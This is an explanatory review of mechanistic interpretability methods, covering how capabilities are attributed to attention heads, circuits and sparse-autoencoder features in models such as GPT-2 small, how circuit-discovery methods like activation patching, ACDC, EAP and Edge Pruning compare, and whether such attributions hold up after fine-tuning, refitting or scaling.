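# Attributing model capabilities to internal components, and whether the attribution survives changes to the model

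## What does it mean to credit a capability to part of a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks. Researchers measure and alter these computations to explain a network's behaviour. Many of their published findings are attributions, which are claims that some part of the network is responsible for something the network can do. The part may be a single attention head that copies names, or a direction in the network's internal vectors that affects whether a chatbot refuses a request.

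An attribution describes a network as it was when researchers examined it. Developers then train the network further, adapt it to a new purpose, retrain the same design from scratch or move on to a larger one. An attribution that was right about the old network may be wrong about the new one. How likely that is depends partly on what the researchers claimed.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at each position, which token comes next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the field's research.

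The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Heads move information between positions. A head computes a "query" at one position, compares it with "keys" from that position and earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average "values" from those same positions. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each entry of the vector between the two multiplications is a neuron.

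Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector they receive; they add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the arithmetic of layer k as follows, where h stands for the vectors at all positions:

h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

After n layers the result is therefore the starting vectors plus everything that any layer has added:

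hₙ = h₀ + Σ [Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)], for k = 1 to n

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every head and MLP reads from it and writes to it. A final matrix converts the last vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating every logit and dividing each result by their sum converts the logits into probabilities.

Attribution relies heavily on this additivity. Apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the logit for "Mary" is a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the starting vector, so we can ask how much of it came from head 9 in layer 9. That share includes only the head's direct contribution. An early head may add almost nothing to the logit directly and still matter a great deal, because it changes the input to later heads.

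### Components, features and circuits

A component is a part of the network's designed architecture, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a neuron. Components are convenient because everyone who studies the model sees the same ones and can switch them off. They are less satisfactory as units of explanation. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds strongly to several concepts with nothing obvious in common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same of attention heads and cites work suggesting that some representations span several layers.

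Many researchers now work with features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations (the vectors it computes on a given input) that represents a concept. Researchers usually find features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on those activations. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any geometric structure that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. They caution that a direction that steers a model towards refusal may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

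A circuit is a small set of components or features, called nodes, and the connections between them, called edges, through which one node takes another's output as input. Identifying a circuit for a task means claiming that this part of the network carries out the task.

### A capability and a test score

The capability side of an attribution is harder to define. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition in which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Under that definition, failing a test does not prove that a model lacks the capability. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likewise treats most capabilities as theoretical properties that no benchmark measures straightforwardly. Circuit researchers need something they can compute, so they use a set of prompts to represent the capability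 and count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on those prompts.

The best-known example is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored GPT-2 small by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one:

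logit(Mary) − logit(John) = log [p(Mary) / p(John)]

Over 100,000 sentences the average was 3.56, and at that value the model gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3% of the sentences.

GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, so about half the time a sample from the model would produce some other word. The logit difference does not reflect this because it compares only the two names. The score also depends on the form of the sentence. When Wang and colleagues inserted a remark such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names appeared twice, the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John did not raise the error rate (0.4%). Heads that explain how the model ranks two names in a certain kind of sentence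 do not necessarily explain a broader ability to work out who receives the drink, which the model may not have.

### What an attribution can assert

"This head is responsible for the task" can mean at least four things. The weakest is that the head takes part, meaning that altering it changes the output. A stronger claim is that the head is necessary, so performance collapses without it. A third is that the head belongs to a group of components that is sufficient, meaning that performance holds up when everything outside the group is disabled. A fourth is that the head performs an identifiable step, such as copying a name to the end of the sentence.

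Barez and colleagues give formulas for necessity and sufficiency. Let M be the model's average score on the task and S the components in question. To "remove" a component, one replaces its activation with a reference value, such as its average. Then:

necessity of S = 1 − M(with S removed) / M(whole model)

sufficiency of S = M(with everything except S removed) / M(whole model)

The indirect object task shows how much these claims can differ. Wang and colleagues traced it to a circuit of 26 heads, in which three "name mover" heads do most of the final copying. When the researchers passed names through the name movers' weights, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head, which is good evidence that these heads copy names. But switching off all three reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads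 that are normally inactive or do something else took over the copying. The name movers take part and perform a nameable step, but by the formula their necessity is about 0.05. The full circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference on its own, although the researchers removed only attention heads and left every MLP running.

A component can also appear necessary for a task without performing the step attributed to it. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) examined how the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model adds and subtracts clock times. Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. Restoring the leading head's normal activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. The type of problem could also be read from the selected heads' activations. A further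 test, however, did not support the conclusion that the leading head carries the instruction "add". Moving its activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but an activation from another subtraction prompt, used as a control, raised it by 1.338. The head seems to carry general information about the prompt, and some untested component may still carry the instruction.

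Published claims often blur these distinctions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as asserting more than the method had established. They counted possible readings of verbs like "encodes", so the figure measures loose wording more than false results. In their view, an experiment that alters a component and averages over many prompts shows only that the alteration is enough to shift behaviour. Showing that the component was necessary on a particular input, or that it is the only mechanism, takes further evidence. By that standard, it is safest to read the necessity formula above as giving the average effect of one sort of removal.

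### Parts, connections and procedure

Attributions also differ in level. "These three heads write the name" is a claim about which parts perform the task. "The name movers respond to the output of an earlier group of heads" is about how the parts are connected. Wang and colleagues also proposed an algorithm: find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, similarly distinguish the "where" of an explanation, its location in the network, from the "what", the algorithm. Mixing up the levels causes disputes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion over whether networks learn the same solution to comparisons made at different levels of abstraction.

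A claim at one level can hold while a claim at another fails. During fine-tuning, for example, a circuit's components (nodes) can change less than the connections between them (edges). In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on arithmetic tasks that the models initially did badly, and extracted circuits during training. Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Some of that difference may come from the extraction method, though. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits that shared as few as 21% of their edges gave equivalent outputs, so a change in edges is weak evidence of a new mechanism.

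The parts can also change while the procedure stays the same. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the indirect object task through the training of Pythia, a family of open models with published intermediate versions. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads filled the gap, and the researchers' measures of how each stage of the procedure depends on the one before stayed steady. Crediting the step to "some head that copies the name the earlier heads leave available" would therefore have been correct throughout, even though crediting it to that specific head would have become wrong within the same training run.

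In a third case, the parts and most of the connections stay the same, but the stated procedure fails. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, left GPT-2 small unchanged and altered only the prompts, so that both names occurred twice. On these prompts the three-step procedure would discard both names and produce no answer, yet GPT-2 small still scored the right name higher about 89% of the time. The circuit the researchers found on these prompts included every head of the original, with an edge overlap of 92% (85% when the right name occurred three times). Either the procedure was never quite the correct description, or the same heads do something else when the sentence changes, and a list of heads and edges isn't enough to tell which.

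A capability may not have a single correct description to preserve. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, on tasks such as reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different subnetworks reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and more than one algorithm perfectly matched the internal states. These results are weak evidence of how common this is in large models, but they show that the usual criteria can accept several incompatible explanations of one unchanged network.

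### The ways a model can change

The word "change" covers several operations, and they differ in whether an old component has an obvious counterpart in the new model.

| Change | What developers do | Counterparts for old components |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Carry on with general next-token training from the existing weights | Yes, same layer and position |
| Full fine-tuning | Train all the weights further on narrower data | Yes |
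| Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) | Freeze the weights and train small matrices that add a correction to them | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Adjust the weights so that outputs earn a higher reward | Yes |
| Refit | Train the same design and data from a new random start | Same slots, but their numbering means nothing |
| Scaling | Train a version with more layers, more heads or longer vectors | None by position |
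| New architecture or objective | Swap the building blocks, or train for a different goal | Sometimes no part of the same kind |

For the first four rows, we can test a claim about head 9 in layer 9 by examining the same head in the updated model. In a refit, that number refers to an arbitrary head, because heads within a layer are interchangeable at the start and training may put a given function in any of them. We therefore have to restate the claim as "some head does this" before we can test it. Even the restated claim may not apply to a new architecture, which can have different kinds of components. DeepSeek-V3, for example, replaces a single MLP with a mixture of experts, in which only a few of many alternative blocks run on each token.

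Tigges and colleagues point out that most deployed language models undergo further training or fine-tuning, while most work on their internals examines one snapshot taken at the end of pretraining. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that when someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 small, nobody typically knows whether it exists in GPT-2 medium, in a refit, or at an earlier point in training. The indirect object researchers did take a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium. A small set of heads again drove the answer directly, but some of them did not attend to the two names, which suggests a more complicated mechanism.

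Sharkey and colleagues list several aims for the field, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and editing their internal mechanisms. A monitor that reads a particular feature works only as long as the feature keeps its meaning, so a developer who releases an updated model needs to know whether the old monitor still applies or the analysis has to be redone.

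## How are the responsible heads, layers and connections found?

Researchers usually begin with activation patching, whether they are analysing a model for the first time or repeating the work after an update. They replace an activation inside the network with one from a run on a different input, then measure how the output changes. Most later, faster methods either automate this experiment or estimate its result.

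### Activation patching

Patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers. For the indirect object task, the clean prompt could be the earlier sentence about John and Mary, which ends "John gave a drink to". The corrupted prompt could end "Mary gave a drink to" instead, which makes "John" the right answer. The experiment then takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
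2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and note the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation of the component under test with the saved clean one. Everything later in the network computes as usual from the altered input.

Suppose the logit difference ("Mary" minus "John") is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.2 in the patched run. The share of the effect that the patch restores is:

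(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.2 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4.2 / 6 = 0.7

Patching in this component's clean activation therefore closes 70% of the gap. Researchers repeat the third run for every component of interest. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so testing them all takes 156 patched runs per pair of prompts. The components' shares of the gap need not add up to 100%, because an early head and a later head that depends on it can each restore most of the same signal.

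The example restores a signal by putting a clean activation into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call denoising in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Researchers can also destroy a signal by putting a corrupted activation into a clean run, which they call noising. Denoising tests whether a component is enough to bring the behaviour back, and noising tests whether the behaviour needs that component.

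The restoring and destroying tests can disagree about the same component. Suppose component C produces the answer only when both A and B send it a signal. Restoring A alone doesn't bring back the answer, because B is still corrupted, so the restoring test finds only C. Destroying either A or B breaks the answer, so the destroying test finds all three. If C needs only one of the two signals, restoring either A or B brings back the answer, but destroying either has no effect because the other remains. The name movers and their backups in the indirect object circuit are an example of this second case.

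Restoring a late component can also make earlier ones look irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by using a head to copy "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron to raise the logit for "Prize" in response to the combination. If the corrupted prompt is random words, restoring the neuron recovers the answer, because its saved activation already includes the head's effect from the clean run. Restoring only the head does not, because "Peace" is still missing, even though disabling either component in the clean run would prevent the answer.

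The result also depends on how the two prompts differ. To find where a model retrieves the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome, one can patch between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". This picks out components that handle the landmark but misses those that respond to any statement about location, because both prompts contain one. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would pick out components that track the language.

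Ablation removes a component without a second prompt by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on receiving something close to the average. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results in GPT-2 small and used averages instead. Using the average removes the information that varies between inputs and keeps what is constant.

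Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to score patches by logit difference because components add to logits more or less directly. The effect on probability is less consistent, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But a patch that only damages the model, so that both names get equal logits, would move the logit difference in the example from −3 to 0, which the formula would misleadingly count as 50% restored. It is therefore worth checking each answer's score separately.

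### Path patching

Changing a component's output affects everything downstream of it. If patching head A changes the answer, A may write directly to the output or act through a later head B. Path patching separates these cases by letting the change reach only one chosen destination. The version Wang and colleagues developed for the indirect object task takes a "sender" head and a "receiver", which can be another head's query, key or value input, or the final vector from which the model computes its logits.

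1. Run the model on the original sentence and on an altered one, and save both sets of activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output taken from the altered sentence. Hold every other head at its original output, let the MLPs recompute, and record the input that the receiver would get.
3. Run the original sentence a final time, give the receiver that recorded input, and let everything after it compute normally.

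Holding the other heads fixed prevents the sender from affecting the receiver through a third head. The change in the final run therefore measures the sender's direct influence on the receiver, including any influence that passes through MLPs. After the two saved runs, testing each sender takes two more runs. Wang and colleagues averaged the results of each test over more than 200 sentence pairs.

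### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Their altered sentences used the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice and no single answer was right. They first patched the path from each head to the logits at the last word. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 each greatly reduced the logit difference. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 each greatly increased the difference, which means they normally push the output away from the right answer.

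The first three heads, the name movers, attended mostly to "Mary" from the last word, with an average attention weight of 0.59. The more weight they gave a name, the more strongly they wrote that name to the output (a correlation above 0.81). These results and the earlier test of their weights make copying the best-supported role in the circuit. The two opposing heads, the negative name movers, attend in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being overconfident when it is wrong.

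To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", the researchers next patched paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries, which help determine which tokens they attend to. Four heads mattered (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), and patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The researchers called these the S-inhibition heads because they suppress attention to the subject of the sentence, "John".

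These heads could be telling the name movers to avoid a particular name or a particular position in the sentence. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues built sentences in which one was intact while the other was random or reversed, and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those sentences into normal runs. The results roughly fitted a sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

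Each signal is coded as 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is coded as 0 when random. The position signal affects the logit difference more than twice as much as the name signal. Reversing both signals moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so "John" then scored above "Mary" by about as much as it had scored below.

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but transmit the position of the first, so some earlier head must have brought that information to the second "John". Patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four candidates. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" back to the first, and the researchers named them duplicate token heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word just after the first "John", which is the typical pattern of an induction head. Induction heads help models continue repeated sequences. If A was followed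 by B earlier in the text, then when A appears again, an induction head attends to B and makes B more likely to come next.

An induction head relies on a previous token head, which records at B that A came just before. Patching paths into the induction heads' keys identified two previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. Unusually, this circuit uses the induction heads' output to mark where the first "John" was, not to predict the next word. When the researchers altered only the position signal in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the names but not the positions produced less than 8% of that drop.

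Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, affect the S-inhibition heads through their keys and have similar but more diffuse attention patterns. The researchers found the last eight by switching off the name movers and looking for heads that took over. They kept those that had a direct effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, and did not already belong to another group. Four of these backup heads closely resemble name movers. The other four copy both names or attend mainly to "John".

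| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" preceded it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first, and pass on the same position |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
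| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy names, chiefly when the name movers are off |

Wang and colleagues also tested some of the heads' roles outside the task, using sequences of 100 random tokens repeated once. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any others in the model. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction, and heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to duplicates. The more diffuse head 0.10 did not attend to duplicates in this test.

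The explanation is weaker for heads further from the output. For lack of time, the researchers skipped the weight-level checks that would show whether the duplicate token heads really detect matches and copy positions. They also did not work out how the induction heads produce a position signal. The explanation leaves out the MLPs too. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of those together reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads are the part of the mechanism that moves information between words, and they depend on other processing that nobody had explained.

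### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit this way takes a long series of experiments and considerable judgement. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) divided the work into three stages: choosing a behaviour and a score to measure it, deciding what counts as a component, and patching repeatedly until only the necessary parts remain. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the third stage.

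One of their test cases was the Greater-Than task, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien had analysed by hand earlier that year and which many later studies use. The model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 41. The score is a difference in probability:

score = p(42) + … + p(99) − [p(00) + … + p(41)]

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) report that GPT-2 small scores 0.81 on clean prompts and −0.46 on corrupted ones. The starting year in corrupted prompts ends in 01, so low numbers can also be correct. According to the manual analysis, attention heads and other early components pick up the starting year, and MLPs in late layers raise the logits of the years after it.

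ACDC treats the model as a graph. For GPT-2 small, the graph has 158 nodes: the heads, the MLPs, the token input and the final logits. Each node has an edge to every later node, because each component's input is the sum of all earlier outputs. A head's query, key and value count as separate inputs. The graph has 32,491 edges, of which 31,320 lead into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits.

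The algorithm starts with all the edges and works from the output back to the input. At each node it tries to remove the incoming edges one at a time, replacing what each edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. If G is the full model, H the current circuit and H′ the circuit without the edge, the removal becomes permanent when:

D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The researcher sets the threshold τ, and a higher value gives a smaller circuit.

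On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 edges. The earlier analysis had found all of them by hand, and they covered all five of its types of component. But ACDC missed the negative name movers in the indirect object circuit unless the threshold was very low, and in one case the order in which it tested the edges changed the result. Conmy and colleagues also ran it on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were certain. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with corrupted values. In a real model the correct circuit isn't known in advance, so an analyst can't use it to check which replacement works better.

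The larger obstacle is the amount of computation ACDC requires. It runs the model over the whole set of prompts roughly once for every edge it tests, which is about 32,000 runs for GPT-2 small.

### Estimating every edge at once

Gradients offer a shortcut. A gradient gives the rate at which an output changes as some internal value changes, and one backward pass through a network yields the gradient at every node's input. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used this to estimate the effect of patching all the edges together, a method they called edge attribution patching (EAP). The score of the edge from u to v is:

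EAP(u→v) = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here aᵤ is node u's output on the clean prompt and a′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted one. L is a loss, which falls as the model does better, such as the negative of the logit difference. ∇ᵥL is the gradient of L with respect to v's input in the clean run. The formula multiplies the change in u's output by this gradient to estimate the change in loss, and the estimate is exact if the loss is linear in v's input. Scoring all the edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many there are. The researcher then ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top ones.

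Averaged over three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. This surprised Syed and colleagues, because EAP's scores were poor estimates of real patching effects. When a small model completed Python documentation, the scores explained only 27% of the variation in the patching results. Sorting important edges from unimportant ones evidently requires less accuracy than measuring their effects.

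Some errors are large enough to misrank edges, though. For example, an output might rise with an activation a until it reaches a ceiling, L(a) = min(a, 1). If the clean activation is 3 and the corrupted activation is 0, patching changes the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect has size 1. But the gradient at the clean activation is 0, so EAP scores the edge as (0 − 3) × 0 = 0 and would drop it from the circuit, even though it completely controls the output.

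Hanna and colleagues borrowed a remedy called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points on the way from the corrupted input to the clean one. The result is EAP-IG:

EAP-IG(u→v) = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

The blending happens at the input. The vectors for the clean and corrupted tokens are x and x′, and the model runs on m mixtures of the two. A slower variant blends the activations inside the network instead. In the example with a single activation, the five points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the other four, so the average slope is 0.2 and the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6, an effect of size 0.6. With more points, the average slope approaches one third, because the response rises over one third of the path, and the estimated size approaches the true value of 1.

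Two points would fall at 1.5 and 3.0 and both miss the slope. In practice, EAP-IG similarly found a poor circuit for Greater-Than with m = 2, while every setting from 3 to 50 worked about equally well. Hanna and colleagues chose m = 5, which makes the method about five times as slow as EAP.

The averaging also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the loss. Plain EAP cannot do this because it takes its gradient at the unaltered model, where the divergence from that model is at its minimum and every gradient is therefore zero.

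Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as circuits from EAP, and sometimes far better. On subject–verb agreement, EAP missed the essential connection from the token input to the first MLP. Removing the nodes left without input then eliminated its 100- and 200-edge circuits entirely. EAP-IG is still an approximation, however. With logit difference as the measure, its indirect object circuits levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits built from real patching scores quickly passed 80%.

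### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG all judge edges one by one, which is risky when two edges matter only in combination. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead trained a mask over all the edges together. The model's own weights stay fixed. Each edge gets an adjustable number z between 0 and 1, which mixes the clean and corrupted values that the edge carries:

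input to v = Σ [zᵤᵥ aᵤ + (1 − zᵤᵥ) a′ᵤ], over all earlier nodes u

At z = 1 the edge works normally, and at z = 0 it carries only the corrupted value. Training adjusts the masks to minimise:

loss = D(model‖circuit) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

The first term is the KL divergence between the outputs of the model and the circuit. In the other terms, s is the share of edges removed and t is a target that rises during training. Training also adjusts the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to keep s close to t. At the end, the method rounds every mask to 0 or 1, and the edges whose masks are 1 form the circuit.

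Edge Pruning takes 3,000 training steps on GPT-2 small, with 32 examples in each. Bhaskar and colleagues compared it with EAP and ACDC on indirect object sentences, keeping about 3.4% of the edges each time and using one H100 GPU. With 200 examples, EAP took 21 seconds, Edge Pruning 46 minutes and ACDC more than five hours. The Edge Pruning circuit was much closer to the full model than the other two, with a KL divergence of 0.25 against 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. With 100,000 examples, Edge Pruning was also faster than EAP (51 minutes against 3 hours 24 minutes), because its number of training steps does not grow with the data. The comparison did not include EAP-IG.

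| Method | Runs needed in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Activation patching of each head and MLP | 2 forward passes, plus 156 |
| Path patching into one receiver | 2 forward passes, plus 2 for each sender |
| ACDC | About 32,000 forward passes, one per edge |
| EAP | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass |
| EAP-IG with m = 5 | 5 forward and 5 backward passes, plus runs to record activations |
| Edge Pruning | 3,000 training steps, each with forward and backward passes |

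All but Edge Pruning incur these costs for every pair of prompts.

Edge Pruning also works on the much larger CodeLlama-13B, a programming model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. The model has 3.87 million edges, far too many for ACDC. On a task of evaluating true-or-false expressions, Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit of 1,041 edges that scored 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. Each search used 32 H100 GPUs for about 35 hours. A circuit of a thousand edges is still hard to interpret, and the researchers could suggest a role for only a small part of a second, similar circuit.

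### The methods in current use

ACDC and plain EAP are now mainly reference points. Methods are usually compared on *MIB* (2025), a benchmark with a public leaderboard that scores how well they locate circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that EAP-IG with blended inputs had the best average performance in MIB's original results. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants in a competition built on the benchmark later that year improved on single methods by combining several of them and by filtering out components with unstable contributions.

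The gradient calculation has also improved. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, which changes how gradients pass through parts of the network and can replace integrated gradients in existing methods. On Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, RelP scored best on three of the benchmark's tasks and second best on the other two. For a new analysis of a large model, EAP-IG is the established choice, and RelP is the strongest recent alternative.

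Researchers often combine a fast method with a slower one. Syed and colleagues got better results by running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remained. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring with coarse or approximate patching, then corrupting everything outside the proposed circuit on a wide range of prompts to confirm it.

All of these methods start from scratch for each new task. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a single program to prune circuits for twelve tasks, then applied it without further training to seven others. Earlier studies had identified 44 components across six of those tasks, and the program's circuits included 42 of them. These circuits were larger than those from a separate search for each task and took more computation to find. A reusable program could reduce the computation needed to analyse a model again after every update, but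 *MechRL* trained and tested this one only on GPT-2 small.

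## How are capabilities traced to learned features?

Circuit searches identify attention heads, MLPs and edges, but these may explain little if the same components also have unrelated functions. Many researchers therefore attribute capabilities to learned features instead.

### More concepts than neurons

Superposition is the usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes how models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they cannot give each concept its own neuron. They instead represent each concept as a direction involving many neurons, and these directions overlap.

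Three concepts can share a vector with only two entries, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only A is present, the vector is (1, 0). Its dot product is 1 with A's direction and −0.5 with B's and C's, so setting negative values to zero leaves only A. When A and B are both present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the same calculation gives 0.5 for each, half the correct value. The arrangement works as long as few concepts occur together, but neither entry of the vector stands for a single concept.

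Attention heads pose a related problem because several can contribute to the same behaviour. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small four-layer language model in which one head puts most of its attention on the previous token. Other heads also attend heavily to that token, so attributing the behaviour to that one head would leave out part of the mechanism.

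### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions and few are present at once, it should be possible to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and save the vector h at one place in the network, such as the residual stream after a middle layer.
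2. Encode h as a longer list of feature activations, z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc). The function σ sets most entries to zero and allows no negative ones.
3. Decode the list into a reconstruction, ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and z gives the amount of each to add.
4. Adjust the matrices W and offsets b to reduce the loss:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + αR(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. R penalises feature activity, usually by summing the activations, and α sets the penalty's weight. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used TopK SAEs on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, with 8,192 features for vectors of 512 entries and k as low as 64. After training, researchers label a feature by reading the text that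 activates it most.

A description with fewer active features is easier to read but less accurate. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured accuracy by explained variance, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations. On GPT-2, raising the number of active features (k) from 32 to 80 increased explained variance from 0.862 to 0.902. The model may use information in the 10 to 14% of variance left unexplained.

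Once a dictionary exists, researchers can ablate or patch features much as they do heads. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits whose nodes are features, arguing that circuits of heads and neurons are too hard to interpret for many practical uses. In their SHIFT technique, a person inspects the features behind a classifier's decisions and ablates those irrelevant to the task. The edited classifiers generalised better, which is some evidence that the feature labels were accurate enough to act on.

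### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activation vector at one point in the model, but not the computation that produced it. An MLP usually sits between one set of SAE features and the next, so a feature's effect on a later one depends on which other features are active.

A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input, using a wider layer in which few features are active. One feature's direct contribution to another is then its activation, which depends on the input, times a weight that is the same for every input. In *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, transcoders for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

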